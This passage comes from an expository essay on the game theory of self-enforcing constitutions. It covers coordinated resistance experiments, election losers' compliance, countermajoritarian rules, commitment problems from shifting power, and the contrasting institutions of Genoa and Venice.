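With θ at 1.5, three states need a discount factor of at least 0.5 and six need 0.6. The requirement rises towards 0.67 as the group grows but never exceeds it, so sufficiently patient states can still cooperate in a large group. But the formula assumes that everyone can see who has contributed, which is harder when there are many states.

When cooperation fails, states can create a centre that detects and penalises shirkers. This works if penalties are high enough and detection likely enough, but the centre and the states then have to divide the gains. Under the folk theorem, they could settle on almost any division, including one that leaves nearly everything with the centre. De Figueiredo and Weingast see the constitution as playing the same role as in a single country, by coordinating the states on a common response when the centre takes too much.

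In their model, the more a state would lose by leaving, the more the centre can extract from it, and the centre will take more from some states than from others. States founding a federation therefore have to weigh the benefits of a more productive centre against a weaker bargaining position later. A centre that creates a federation by dividing up its own territory keeps more of the gains than one created by independent states.

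De Figueiredo and Weingast illustrate both dangers with American history. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could only ask the states for money, and they often failed to pay. In the nullification crisis of 1832–33, South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders. President Andrew Jackson threatened force, and no other state joined the resistance, although Congress did lower the tariff. South Carolina resembled the lone victim in Weingast's game, because other states did not accept that the tariff was a violation they had to resist.

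### The game in the laboratory

Cason and Mui's experiments show which equilibrium people reach when they know the payoffs. In the experiments, 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia played for money in groups of one leader and two responders. The instructions used neutral labels instead of words like "transgress". In one condition the groups changed every round, which approximates playing only once. In others they stayed together for 50 rounds, for eight rounds, or for an indefinite time with a one-in-eight chance of ending after each round. Cason and Mui ran each condition with and without communication. In the versions with communication, responders saw the leader's choice and could then send each other a private, non-binding message about whether they meant to resist.

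The table gives average rates after the first 20 rounds. "Joint resistance" is the share of attacks on a single responder that both responders resisted.

| Condition | Leader violates: no messages | Leader violates: messages | Joint resistance: no messages | Joint resistance: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |
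| Same group for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same group, indefinite end | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |

The indefinite games come closest to Weingast's theory. A seven-in-eight chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 0.25 needed for the equilibrium in which the leader respects both responders. Yet without messages, most groups did not reach this equilibrium, and leaders committed violations in 88% of rounds, not significantly less than when groups changed every time.

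One reason is that a ruler can use repetition too. Weingast had considered how the groups might punish each other for acquiescing, but not how a ruler might punish a beneficiary for resisting. Leaders did this in eight-round games where violations persisted. They made the beneficiary the next victim in 8 of 9 cases where only the beneficiary had resisted a first-round attack, and in 10 of 13 where the first victim had resisted too.

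Cason and Mui then reshuffled the responders' labels every round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted. Resistance by beneficiaries rose from 12.8% to 30.2%, and joint resistance from 8.4% to 24.8%. Secret ballots offer similar protection, since a ruler cannot single out the supporters who voted against him.

The beneficiary's message mattered most. The two responders resisted together in 48% to 70% of cases, depending on the condition, when both had announced that they would, but in less than 4% when only the victim had. Victims have an obvious reason to want resistance, so a beneficiary learns little from their messages, while a victim can learn from a beneficiary's message that they have an ally.

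Messages helped even when groups changed every round, when a purely selfish beneficiary would never resist. Some participants evidently disliked the violation enough to give up money to stop it. In the 2007 article that first reported these games, Cason and Mui found that communication raised the share of rounds without a violation from 7% to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether responders communicated before or after the leader's choice.

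Results varied widely between sessions. In the 50-round games with messages, one session had violations in 10% of rounds and another in 94%, and most conditions had only six to eight sessions. Students who risk a few dollars may also behave differently from citizens who risk prison. However, the results do not depend on having one person in each role. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced every player with a group and found the same rates of violation and resistance.

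The private messages also suggest why rulers monitor conversations. A ruler who can read the messages can punish a beneficiary for merely planning to resist. Cason and Mui give the example of China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names.

### Disputed and gradual violations

Laboratory participants knew exactly what the leader had done, but citizens often disagree about what their leaders have done. Ingham's (2025) *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* explains how such disputes can weaken resistance to later abuses. It starts with "conditional defenders", citizens who will defend democracy if they expect enough others to join them. Suppose a prosecutor charges an opposition politician with a crime. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence on whether this is an abuse of power, so conditional defenders sincerely disagree, and some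 protest while others accept the charge.

People who care only about their own party would behave in the same two ways. Each side may therefore conclude that the other doesn't care about the rules. Conditional defenders then expect less help next time and become less willing to act, even against an obvious abuse. A lawful act can do this damage if enough people doubt that it is lawful. Ingham's example is the US Senate's refusal in 2016 to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee for the Supreme Court. No written rule required hearings, but people disagreed about whether an unwritten one did.

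Disagreement can also make people resist when no one has broken the rules. Ordinary voters cannot inspect a national count, so they rely on officials, journalists and politicians to tell them whether it was fair. Ingham argues that the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is what the theory predicts people will do when they are convinced that an election was stolen. Elections give a clear signal only if citizens trust roughly the same sources about what happened.

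A ruler can also avoid giving a clear signal by moving slowly. Ingham quotes Fearon's description of elected rulers who undermine democracy in steps, each "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". They might accuse an opponent of a crime, buy a television station or fill an electoral commission with supporters. This works in Weingast's game because resisting costs each group 1, so a step that takes only 0.5 from each is not worth resisting for its own sake, even if both groups are certain to act together. After twelve steps, each group has lost as much as in one open attack. To stop the process early, the groups have to agree that a small loss is the start of a larger one, which is harder than agreeing that a ruler has cancelled an election.

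In Ingham's theory, officials who value democracy have a reason to avoid lawful actions that many people will see as violations. Aspiring autocrats have the opposite incentive, since each dispute makes citizens less able to resist together later. But a disputed action may sometimes be the best way to protect democracy from another threat. Ingham calls this the "Democrat's Dilemma", and he doesn't think his theory can settle it in general.

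## Keeping the losers of political contests inside the rules

A defeated party that is strong enough to fight needs its own reason to accept the result. The political scientist Adam Przeworski made this problem central to the theory of democracy in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), which describes democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections". He argued that losers comply when they expect to do better by accepting defeat and competing again than by fighting.

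### When a loser complies

Suppose that in each term of office the winner gets W and the loser gets a smaller amount, L. The current loser has probability *p* of winning each later election, and δ is its discount factor from one term to the next. If fighting is worth F to it in total, it complies when

L + δ[*p*W + (1 − *p*)L]/(1 − δ) > F.

Suppose the two sides divide 10 each term, with δ at 0.8 and *p* at one half. If the loser rebels, they settle this and every later dispute by force. Each side then has an even chance of taking all 10 in any term but loses 0.8 to the fighting. That averages 4.2 a term, so fighting is worth 21 in total. If the winner of an election takes 7 and leaves 3, the loser gets 3 now and an average of 5 in each later term. Complying is then worth 23, so the loser complies. If the winner takes all 10, complying is worth only 20, so the loser fights, even though its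 strength, patience and chance of winning haven't changed.

The less a winner takes, the less hope of winning a loser needs:

| Winner's share of the 10 | Chance of winning later elections at which complying matches fighting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% |
| 8 | 45.8% |
| 7 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 12.5% |

In *Elections as a conflict processing mechanism*, Przeworski, Rivero and Xi (2015) use a fuller model and reach a similar result, that elections survive only if incumbents are less likely to win where more policy depends on the outcome.

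A loser's hopes also depend on whether it trusts the other side to hold fair elections. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains how compliance can break down without that trust. If one party tries to overturn an election, its rival may expect it to rig later ones once in power. The rival then has less reason to accept its next defeat, which makes the first party more suspicious.

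The inequality could hold even without voters. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski imagines choosing governments by coin toss. Governments would have no electoral reason to please anyone, yet both sides might comply because each expected a turn in power. The two sides don't simply divide everything permanently according to their strength, he argues, because no contract can cover every future decision. Whoever makes the remaining decisions can use them to grow stronger and then break the contract, so it is safer to let that power change hands. Unlike a coin toss, voting also shows both sides who would resist and over what. It once roughly predicted who would win a fight too, but Przeworski thinks it lost much of that value when war became a job for professionals.

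### Three conditions for a lasting constitution

Przeworski's inequality covers one party at one moment. Mittal and Weingast, in *Constitutional Stability and the Deferential Court*, give the fullest list of criteria in this literature for a whole constitution to last:

- **Limit condition:** the constitution protects what those able to overthrow it value most.
- **Consensus condition:** citizens share focal points for acting together against officials who break the rules.
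- **Adaptive efficiency:** people can revise the rules after a shock so that the limit and consensus conditions still hold.

The conditions support one another. A promise to leave the losers' property alone won't reassure them unless enough citizens would resist a government that broke it. Even a credible promise may stop being enough when wealth or population shifts. Mittal and Weingast think the US Supreme Court has often helped with all three conditions by taking some subjects out of politics, setting clear public limits on government and reinterpreting old rules. They also note that it did not always help, as in the late 1860s and the mid-1930s.

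### What powerful groups fear losing

The limit condition rests on what Mittal and Weingast call the rationality of fear. A group may support a coup even if it thinks disaster is unlikely. Suppose the group would lose 5 by supporting a coup that is sure to succeed, and the coup would prevent a loss of 100. Supporting it is worthwhile once the group thinks the larger loss is more than 5% likely. A government that never intends to ruin its opponents can therefore provoke them into supporting a coup if it can't convince them of that.

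Mittal and Weingast name Spain in 1936 and Chile in 1973 as cases where high stakes led to a coup. In Spain, elections could decide the future of the great estates and the Catholic Church's schools, and both left and right came to see some results as too dangerous to accept. Socialists led an uprising in October 1934, after a Catholic conservative party that had defeated them in an election entered the government. In July 1936, five months after a left-wing coalition won an election, part of the army rebelled and started a civil war.

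Chile elected a socialist president, Salvador Allende, in 1970, and his government took over large estates and major industries. Weingast (2015), in *Capitalism, Democracy, and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, argues that landowners supported the 1973 coup because they feared for their property. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, suggests that the right may have been willing to follow Chile's constitution only while it held power.

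Neither case tests the limit condition well, because after any coup an observer can say the stakes must have been too high. A better test would measure how threatened powerful groups felt beforehand, including in countries where no coup followed. The early United States comes closer because its protections for slaveholders held for decades and then failed, which allows a comparison within one country.

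For about seventy years, American politicians kept slavery largely out of national contests. The balance between free and slave states in the Senate let the South block hostile laws even as the North's population grew faster. Until 1860, every president was either a Southerner or a Northerner with significant Southern support. According to Grossman, the South lost these protections after California joined the Union as a free state in 1850, Kansas failed to join as a slave state, and no other territory was ready to restore the Senate balance. Abraham Lincoln then won the presidency on a platform of banning slavery from the territories, without carrying any Southern state.

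The platform did not call for abolishing slavery where it existed. But Jefferson Davis, who became president of the seceding states, argued that the ban would make slave property almost worthless. Eleven states left the Union. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, conclude that the constitution was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. The order of events fits the limit condition well, because slaveholders left only after losing their veto.

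### When no constitution can replace fighting

The loss of the old protections does not explain why the two sides failed to agree on new ones. Grossman's model addresses this by identifying when any constitution could replace fighting. In it, two groups repeatedly dispute a single issue, and a constitution sets each side's chance of winning the right to decide it. Grossman finds that such a constitution is easier to design when neither side has a large advantage in fighting, when fighting costs a lot compared with what is in dispute, and when both sides care about the future.

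Let *q* be group A's probability of winning a fight. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of fighting to A and B, each as a fraction of what full control of the issue is worth to that group. If the winner of a constitutional contest may take everything, a self-enforcing constitution is possible only when δ is at least as large as each of

*q* − *a*, 1 − *q* − *b*, and 1 − *a* − *b*.

If the constitution can also limit what the winner takes, δ must instead be at least as large as each of

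(*q* − *a*)/(*q* + *b*), (1 − *q* − *b*)/(1 − *q* + *a*), and (1 − *a* − *b*)/(1 + *a* + *b*).

In the earlier example, *q* is 0.5 and both costs are 0.08. Without limits, the parties need a discount factor of at least 0.84, but theirs is only 0.8. Well-chosen limits lower the threshold to 0.72, which they meet.

The limits can also be too strict for the winner to accept. A winner who ignores them gets all 10 now and an average of 4.2 in later terms, worth 26.8 in total. Respecting them is worth the winner's share plus 20, so the winner must be able to keep at least 6.8. The loser will accept a winner's share of up to 9, so any limit between 6.8 and 9 gives both sides a reason to comply.

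If one side would win nine fights out of ten, the required discount factor rises to about 0.84 even with the best limits, so the parties' 0.8 is again too low. When the weaker side wins a contest, it has to leave the stronger side enough to keep the stronger side from fighting, but the weaker side would then rather break the limit and take everything for one term.

Doubling the stakes has a similar effect. If the sides have 20 to divide instead of 10 and fighting costs the same, the requirement rises to 0.85. If the model is right, constitutions can prevent very costly wars but may fail in the disputes that matter most to people.

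Grossman thinks slavery became such a dispute. Living conditions for Northern workers worsened from the late 1840s, and free farmland in the West became one of their main demands. The slave economy was growing quickly, and slaveholders wanted the same land. The Crittenden Compromise of December 1860 would have given slavery explicit constitutional protection where it existed and in some of the territories, but both sides rejected it. Slaveholders also did not trust an offer of compensation for emancipation, because they believed Britain had broken its promises to planters in the West Indies once the planters lost political power.

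This history supports the claim that the dispute had become more important, but nobody can measure whether it had crossed the model's threshold. The model also assumes that both sides know their odds of winning and how much they would lose by fighting. Many people in 1861 expected a short war, so misjudgement may have mattered as much as the importance of the dispute. Grossman also assumes that winning a contest does not improve the winner's odds in a later fight. If it does, as Przeworski feared, compromise is harder than the formulas imply.

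### Rules that restrain majorities

Constitutions often lower the stakes through countermajoritarian rules, which stop an elected majority from doing everything it wants. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, distinguish rules that limit how a majority governs from rules that help a particular group win elections. Limits on governing reduce the gap between W and L in the inequality above, while rules that help a group win raise *p*.

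If a change to property law needs a two-thirds vote, a group with just over a third of the votes can keep the existing law. An official with a veto can block the change without any votes. Reserved powers go further by taking a subject, such as the army's budget, away from the elected government. Extra seats for thinly populated regions can help a group that expects to be a national minority but is strong in those regions.

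*Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) argues that many successful transitions to democracy have relied on rules that limit the power of majorities. These rules give the old elite a reason to accept elections they expect to lose. But the supporters of democracy must also be able to punish the old elite for breaking the bargain, or the elite could accept the protections and still seize power when it suited them.

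Chile shows how much an outgoing regime can demand. General Augusto Pinochet, who took power in the 1973 coup, left nine appointed senators, an amnesty for the military and a guaranteed minimum for military spending. In the first election after his rule, the centre-left won 55% of the vote and 22 of 39 elected Senate seats, but the appointed senators gave his conservative allies a majority. Helmke and Paine report that Alberts and her colleagues think these protections were essential to persuading Pinochet to leave. Chileans later removed some of them, as trust grew and the threat of another coup receded.

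Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) extend the argument to established democracies in *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*. They claim that every successful constitution limits the stakes of power, and that making a government more responsive to majorities raises those stakes. Supporters of majority rule should therefore welcome restrictions that protect groups able to disrupt the constitution.

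Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, challenged an earlier version of this argument by asking which restrictions on majority rule are needed. They accept that courts and constitutions must protect individual liberties and fair elections from majorities. But they see no similar need for rules that let a minority win power or permanently block ordinary laws. Norway abolished the extra representation of rural areas in 1952 and its upper chamber in 2009, and remains stable. Denmark, Sweden, Finland and New Zealand also give majorities wide powers.

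Levitsky and Ziblatt argue that these countries lower the stakes in other ways. Wealthy people have less to fear from elections if a conservative party often wins them, if inequality is low or if they can move their money abroad. In the model in Przeworski's *Democracy as an equilibrium* (2005), political parties limit how much they redistribute because taking more would provoke a fight, so democracy can last without constitutional limits. Parties can redistribute more in rich countries because people there have too much to lose by turning against democracy.

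These arguments don't refute the limit condition, but they weaken the case for any particular countermajoritarian rule. Norway may have been able to abolish its protections because no powerful group still depended on them, so its example doesn't show that every country could safely do the same. A new democracy facing an army that fears prosecution is in a different position, and Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that special protections may have helped some countries become democratic.

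### Protections that outlive their purpose

Helmke and Paine argue that old protections can become dangerous. Some rules, such as guarantees of free speech, protect whichever party is out of power, while others favour one party. A rule that favours one party helps stabilise democracy only if that party would otherwise be better placed to overthrow it by force. Without that threat, the rule gives the party an unfair advantage it can use to gain more power legally.

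Their main example is the United States today, where they think neither a rebellion nor a coup is a realistic way to take power. Every state has two senators regardless of its population. This did not always favour one party, but rural voters have become more Republican and urban voters more Democratic. A Republican advantage in the Senate can affect other institutions, because the Senate confirms federal judges and can block bills the House has passed. Senate seats also count towards each state's votes in the Electoral College, which chooses the president.

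The advantage also weakens the threat of retaliation, which would normally restrain both parties. State legislatures draw the districts for the House, and a party can draw them to its own benefit. Democrats find this harder than Republicans do because Democratic voters are concentrated in cities, where a few districts can contain many of them. The House passed bills in 2019 and 2021 to have independent commissions draw the districts, but the bills failed in the Senate.

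The evidence for this argument is mixed. Helmke and Paine acknowledge that the Senate has changed hands often in recent decades and that Democrats held it at the time of writing. Both parties have also discarded restraints. Democrats ended the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, for most judicial nominations in 2013, and Republicans did so for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. In 2024 the Republican candidate won the most votes as well as the presidency, so the Electoral College's bias did not decide the result. Helmke and Paine show how a protection could help erode democracy, but they do not measure how much of the erosion it caused.

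Giving protections an end date is one way to reduce the danger. South Africa guaranteed minority parties a place in the cabinet only for a period after apartheid. But a group that could still fight will accept an end date only if it expects to be safe by then. Once it is no longer dangerous, it may still have enough votes to keep its protection.

### Protecting the powerful

The limit condition directs protection to those who can overthrow the constitution, who are often not the people who need it most. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, find that outgoing authoritarian elites frequently design democratic institutions to shield themselves from the law and keep unfair political and economic advantages. An amnesty may persuade soldiers to give up power, but their victims lose the chance of justice. And if only dangerous groups receive special protection,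 weak groups have a reason to become dangerous.

Rodriguez and Weingast reply that "a constitution does no one any good if it quickly fails". This is a serious argument where the likely alternative is a dictatorship or a civil war that would hurt the weak most, but it is much less convincing for people whom the constitution helps to oppress. Mittal and Weingast say that self-enforcing democracy returned to the United States after the Compromise of 1877, but only for white men. The Compromise ended the federal army's protection of Black citizens in the South.

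Before the Civil War, too, stability had depended on protecting slaveholders, because they could break up the Union and the people they enslaved could not. The constitutional bargain held for seventy years and helped to keep people in slavery. About four million were enslaved when the war began, and they gained their freedom because the bargain failed.

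## What happens when power and circumstances shift

The philosopher John Rawls thought that a political settlement based only on self-interest would fail once one side grew much stronger. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he called such a settlement a modus vivendi and compared it to a treaty between two rival states, each ready to pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions change. His example was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it became dominant. Rawls preferred an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice because they think them right. A group that holds those principles would keep to them even after it became strong enough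 to ignore them.

Rawls expected a modus vivendi, a settlement based on self-interest, to come first. If its institutions work well for long enough, people see others doing their part, begin to trust them and gradually adopt the principles. So even on his view, self-interest has to sustain the settlement for some time.

### Can self-interest survive a change in power?

*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu 2021, *American Political Science Review*) uses the models of Przeworski, Weingast and others to defend the modus vivendi. Basu argues that comparing it to a treaty is misleading, because states get their power from outside the treaty, while much of the power in a democracy comes with offices that the settlement creates and regularly reassigns. Citizens know from the start that they will sometimes be out of office, and they join because they expect to gain overall, so a change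 of government gives them no new reason to leave.

Basu also disputes Rawls's view that self-interested citizens would support only the procedures of democracy. In Weingast's game, a group that wants help later has to defend its rival now, even against a violation that benefits the group. Self-interested citizens therefore have reason to tolerate opponents, compromise and accept short-term losses, much as Rawls's principled citizens would. To distinguish this from ordinary selfishness, Basu borrows two terms from the political theorist Danielle Allen. "Rivalrous" people pursue their interests without regard to the effect on others, while "equitable" people also pursue their interests but give high priority to keeping the relationship going.

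This is a good answer for power that changes hands through elections. But it is partly true by definition, because a settlement that gave winners or losers a reason to break it would not count as self-enforcing. Rawls worried that a settlement might be self-enforcing today but not later, for example if one faith became dominant, which no election controls. Basu accepts that unforeseen changes can make cooperation less valuable, but replies that nobody can overturn a democracy alone, so it can survive if enough citizens still expect one another to defend it. This is less reassuring when the party that has grown stronger is a group large enough to fight, rather than a small faction.

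A small shift in power can be enough to end compliance, as the earlier example of election losers shows. In that example, the winner of each election kept 7 out of 10, each side would have won half of all fights, and both complied. Suppose side A becomes able to win 55% of fights. After losing an election, A can get 23.5 in total by fighting and only 23 by complying. After winning one, it can get 28.8 by taking everything and 27 by respecting the limit. A now has reason to break the rules whether it wins or loses, although its chance of winning elections has not changed.

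Shared principles would help here. If A's members felt a breach of fair terms as a loss of 2, they would comply in both cases. Rawls had something stronger in mind, since people committed to justice don't simply weigh the loss from acting unjustly against the gains. But principled citizens also have a coordination problem. As *When Public Reason Fails Us* points out, people with a sense of justice want to treat others fairly only if they are reasonably sure others will do the same. A whole society of such people might act unjustly because each doubts the rest. They face a stag hunt, so they need focal points just as self-interested citizens do.

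### Why a declining party may act early

An expected shift in power can cause conflict. A party that expects to become weaker may fight now, while its chances are good, because it cannot trust the rising party to treat it well later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising party would like to bind its future self but cannot. James Fearon made this argument about wars between states in 1995, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gave a general condition under which bargaining fails for this reason.

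Suppose two sides have 10 to divide this year and 90 to divide over all later years. Whoever wins a fight takes everything, but fighting destroys a tenth of what is left to divide. One side is growing weaker, and would win 60% of the time if it fought now and 40% if it fought later.

1. If the declining side fights now, it can expect 60% of 90, or 54. The rising side can expect 36.
2. To prevent this, the rising side can give up all 10 of this year's benefits.
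3. Next year, the rising side could fight for 60% of 81, or 48.6, and will not accept less. That leaves the declining side at most 41.4 of the later 90.
4. By waiting, the declining side therefore gets at most 51.4. It does better by fighting now.

Yet both sides would prefer a peaceful split that gives the declining side 58 and the rising side 42. That split requires the rising side to accept 42 of the later 90, when it could get 48.6 by fighting. Both sides know this now, so a promise to accept 42 is not credible.

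Powell's condition compares the shift in power with what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, the rising side's expected payoff from a fight grows by 12.6, from 36 to 48.6, while peace saves only 10. A smaller shift would leave room for a deal:

| Rising side's chance of winning later | Most the declining side can get by waiting | Can it beat the 54 from fighting now? |
|---|---|---|
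| 40% | 67.6 | Yes |
| 50% | 59.5 | Yes |
| 60% | 51.4 | No |
| 70% | 43.3 | No |

The break-even point is about 57%. These figures assume that the rising side later takes only what it could get by fighting. If it bargains harder, even a smaller shift could lead to war.

The speed of the shift matters too. If the rising side's chance went from 40% to 60% over two years instead of one, with another 10 to divide in the second year, that side could give up 20 before the shift was complete. The declining side could then get as much as 56.8 by waiting.

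Access to loans or foreign aid can also help prevent war because it increases what a party can offer today, as Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. If the rising side could borrow 3 against its future income and hand that over as well, the declining side would get 54.4 and have no reason to fight. The rising side would still end up with 45.6, better than the 36 it could expect from a war now.

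The rising side could also limit its own future power. States do this when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes, and Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why they don't always do so if the alternative is war. In the example, the rising side would only need to hold its later chance of winning below 57%. But the declining side has to believe that the limit will last. Abandoning a weapons programme offers it little security if the rising side could quickly restart the programme.

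Concessions can themselves shift power, for example when a state gives up land that is useful in a war. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which the states never fight, provided that each concession changes their military strength only slightly. One side keeps demanding a little more, and the other concedes each time because it would do no better by resisting. But if a piece of land, such as a mountain pass, gives its holder a sudden advantage, the state that controls it may prefer to fight rather than give it up.

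Testing the theory requires knowing what leaders expected, which is hard to observe. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) used a statistical model to estimate states' future power. It found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war increased, a rival became more likely to start a war against it. This supports the theory, although the model's estimates may differ from what leaders believed.

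Powell is cautious about how often shifts are large enough. A state that expects to fall behind can spend more on arms and less on other things, which should make the shift smaller. He does find some support in work by Fearon and the political scientist David Laitin, who studied 30 randomly chosen civil wars out of 139 since 1945. Changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the war, and most did not seem to result from events in the war. An outside ally can switch sides faster than a country can build an army, so changes in foreign support are one plausible source of sudden shifts.

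The same reasoning applies to parties that can act early in other ways. A group that expects to lose influence in a federation may leave while it still can, and partners in a joint project may pull out before the host state can take control of the project's assets.

### Institutions that change the conditions they depend on

The shifts described so far came from outside the institution. But an institution can also gradually change wealth, loyalties and military strength, and so affect whether people keep following its rules. *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (Greif and Laitin 2004) proposes how this happens. It responds to the objection that nothing inside an institution can make it change if everyone's best choice is to comply.

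Equilibrium models explain variables, such as whether two clans cooperate, and treat parameters, such as the clans' wealth or patience, as fixed. Greif and Laitin add quasi-parameters, conditions that the institution gradually changes but that people's behaviour does not immediately respond to. An analyst can treat a clan's wealth as fixed over a year, but over a century cooperation may have made the clan rich and given it more to fight over.

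Greif and Laitin give three reasons why small changes often have no immediate effect. People may not know about a change or understand what it means. They rely on familiar rules because their attention is limited. Even those who notice a change may keep following the old rule because they expect everyone else to.

An institution reinforces itself if these slow changes widen the range of conditions under which people would comply. It undermines itself if they narrow that range. In their formal example, a prisoner's dilemma, each party gets *b* when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, and a party that defects against a cooperating partner gets *b* + *e*. The earlier condition for the grim trigger then becomes

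δ ≥ *e*/(*b* + *e*).

If *b* and *e* are both 2, the parties need a discount factor of at least 0.5. Suppose theirs is 0.6, but each period of cooperation reduces *b* by 0.1. They keep cooperating for seven periods, and an observer sees no change. In the eighth, *b* falls to 1.3, the threshold rises above 0.6 and cooperation collapses. If *b* had instead risen by 0.1 each period, the threshold would have fallen to 0.4 after ten periods, and cooperation could have survived a loss of patience that would have ended it at the start.

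The seven periods of cooperation depend on the parties not knowing that *b* is falling. If both knew, they would also know that cooperation must eventually end. The reasoning that undoes an agreement with a fixed end date would then apply, and they would never start cooperating. In practice, parties who see the decline coming may be able to redesign the institution.

An institution can reinforce itself without becoming more beneficial. Greif and Laitin give the example of state pensions. Pensions help people live longer and may lead them to have fewer children, since they no longer depend on children in old age. With fewer workers for each pensioner, the scheme offers a worse return. But pensioners also make up a larger share of voters, so cutting pensions becomes harder.

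### Venice and Genoa

Greif and Laitin apply the theory to two Italian trading cities, Genoa and Venice. In both, powerful clans cooperated because it made them rich, though each clan might have gained by seizing control. Genoa's arrangements weakened over time, while Venice's grew stronger.

From 1096 Genoa chose consuls from its main clans. In Greif and Laitin's account, each clan expected a rival to seize the city if it could, and only the threat of armed resistance prevented a takeover. The arrangement worked at first, and trade made the city richer. The new wealth made control of the city more valuable, so the clans fortified their neighbourhoods, recruited followers and taught their members to avenge any insult to the clan.

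An outside threat hid the problem for a time. From 1154, the emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, which gave Genoa's clans a strong reason to stay united. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew him away, and Genoa fell into a long civil war of its own that was especially destructive between 1189 and 1194.

In 1194, under pressure from a later emperor who needed its navy, Genoa hired an outsider, called a podestà, to govern for a year. He brought his own soldiers and judges and could side against any clan that tried to take over. The city paid him at the end of his term. A clan that had seized power would have had no reason to pay him, so he had a reason to prevent a takeover. This arrangement was one answer to Hurwicz's question about who guards the guardians, and it restored peace for a while.

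However, the podestà balanced the clans' military strength without reducing it, and each clan still wanted to be ready for the next fight. Families formed larger groups called alberghi, often taking the name of the most powerful clan, and by the fifteenth century about thirty of these dominated the city. Commoners also grew rich from trade and organised as a political force. Eventually a podestà could no longer maintain the balance, and the system collapsed.

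Venice's clans had also fought for centuries, in their case over the office of doge, the city's ruler. In 1032 the Venetians began to limit the doge's power with advisory councils, and in 1172 they established that he should never act against his councillors' advice. To choose a new doge, they drew thirty names by lot from the Great Council, then went through nine more rounds of lots and selection. No family could have more than one member on a committee, and nobody could vote on a relative. Other offices had short terms, which gave many clans a turn.

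These rules shared the benefits of trade among the clans, and each clan expected the others to unite against any that tried to take over by force. A private army or a large following of commoners was therefore less useful than in Genoa. As the clans invested less in fighting and their members came to identify more with the city, the rules became easier to sustain. Growing trade had increased the temptation to seize Genoa, but in Venice it gave every clan more to lose if the system failed.

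The strongest evidence for the theory comes from Genoa. The city faced no serious outside threat before 1154 or after 1164, but it was peaceful in the first period and in civil war in the second. The cause was probably internal, and growing wealth and better-armed clans are likely candidates. The comparison with Venice is less conclusive because the cities may have differed from the beginning. Greif and Laitin suggest that Venice started with a more equal balance between its clans and had a series of able leaders.

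They also acknowledge a risk of circular reasoning, since one can always call a lasting institution self-reinforcing after the fact. To reduce that risk, they propose testing a prediction they did not use to build the theory: marriages between clans should have become more common in Venice than in Genoa.

### Revising the bargain

Genoa introduced the podestà only after its earlier bargain had failed. Adaptive efficiency, the third of Mittal and Weingast's conditions, requires people to revise their bargain after a shock, ideally before the bargain fails.

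A successful revision has to give both sides reason to comply again. In the example where side A becomes able to win 55% of fights, this happens if A keeps 8 instead of 7 when it wins an election and B's terms stay the same. B then averages 4.5 a term instead of 5, but it would average only 3.7 by fighting. The range of shares that works is narrow. A still gains by breaking the rules if its share when it wins is below 7.6, and B would rather take everything the next time it wins if A's share is above 8.1.

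Amending the text gives everyone a new, publicly known limit to defend. Amending the US Constitution normally requires the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so one party can rarely do it alone. But broad agreement is hardest to get when a shift in power has divided the country. In the example, B might also refuse to concede anything because it thinks A is bluffing.

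Reinterpretation can be quicker. Judges and officials apply the old words to new circumstances, and citizens keep a text they already recognise. But one side may believe the judges have invented a rule. Under Ingham's theory of disputed violations, citizens who disagree about whether the judges broke the rules may trust each other less the next time.

Rules that are easy to change also protect less. If a bare majority can amend the constitution, A's promise to leave B a share of 3 lasts only until A wins an election and lawfully cuts the share to 0. B then loses the legal guarantee and can no longer count on citizens' help, because people who would resist an open violation may accept a lawful amendment. Making the rule harder to change gives B more security today, but it also makes a peaceful revision less likely when the balance of power shifts.

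Politicians seem to respond to this trade-off. In a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, which Powell summarises, a party that expects to stay in office prefers flexible policies it can adjust later, while one that expects to lose office prefers to lock its policies in, even though they may fit future conditions badly.

Evidence from American states supports the model. Many states have laws that require agencies to give notice, gather information and face court review when they make policy, which makes existing policies harder to reverse. De Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to pass such laws when they expected their control to be temporary. Powell calls this study and a similar one on governors' veto powers the strongest statistical evidence that expected shifts in power lead parties to act inefficiently. He adds that this evidence has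 limited relevance where institutions are weak. In an American legislature, a change of a few seats can transfer a great deal of power because everyone accepts the rule that gives control to the majority.

One compromise is to make some rules harder to change than others. An ordinary majority might set tax rates, while abolishing a minority's veto would also need that minority's consent. Powerful groups then keep the protections they care about most, and the government can still adapt in other areas. But this doesn't help when the protected subject is itself in dispute, as slavery was before the American Civil War.

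## Why few states join a treaty that demands much

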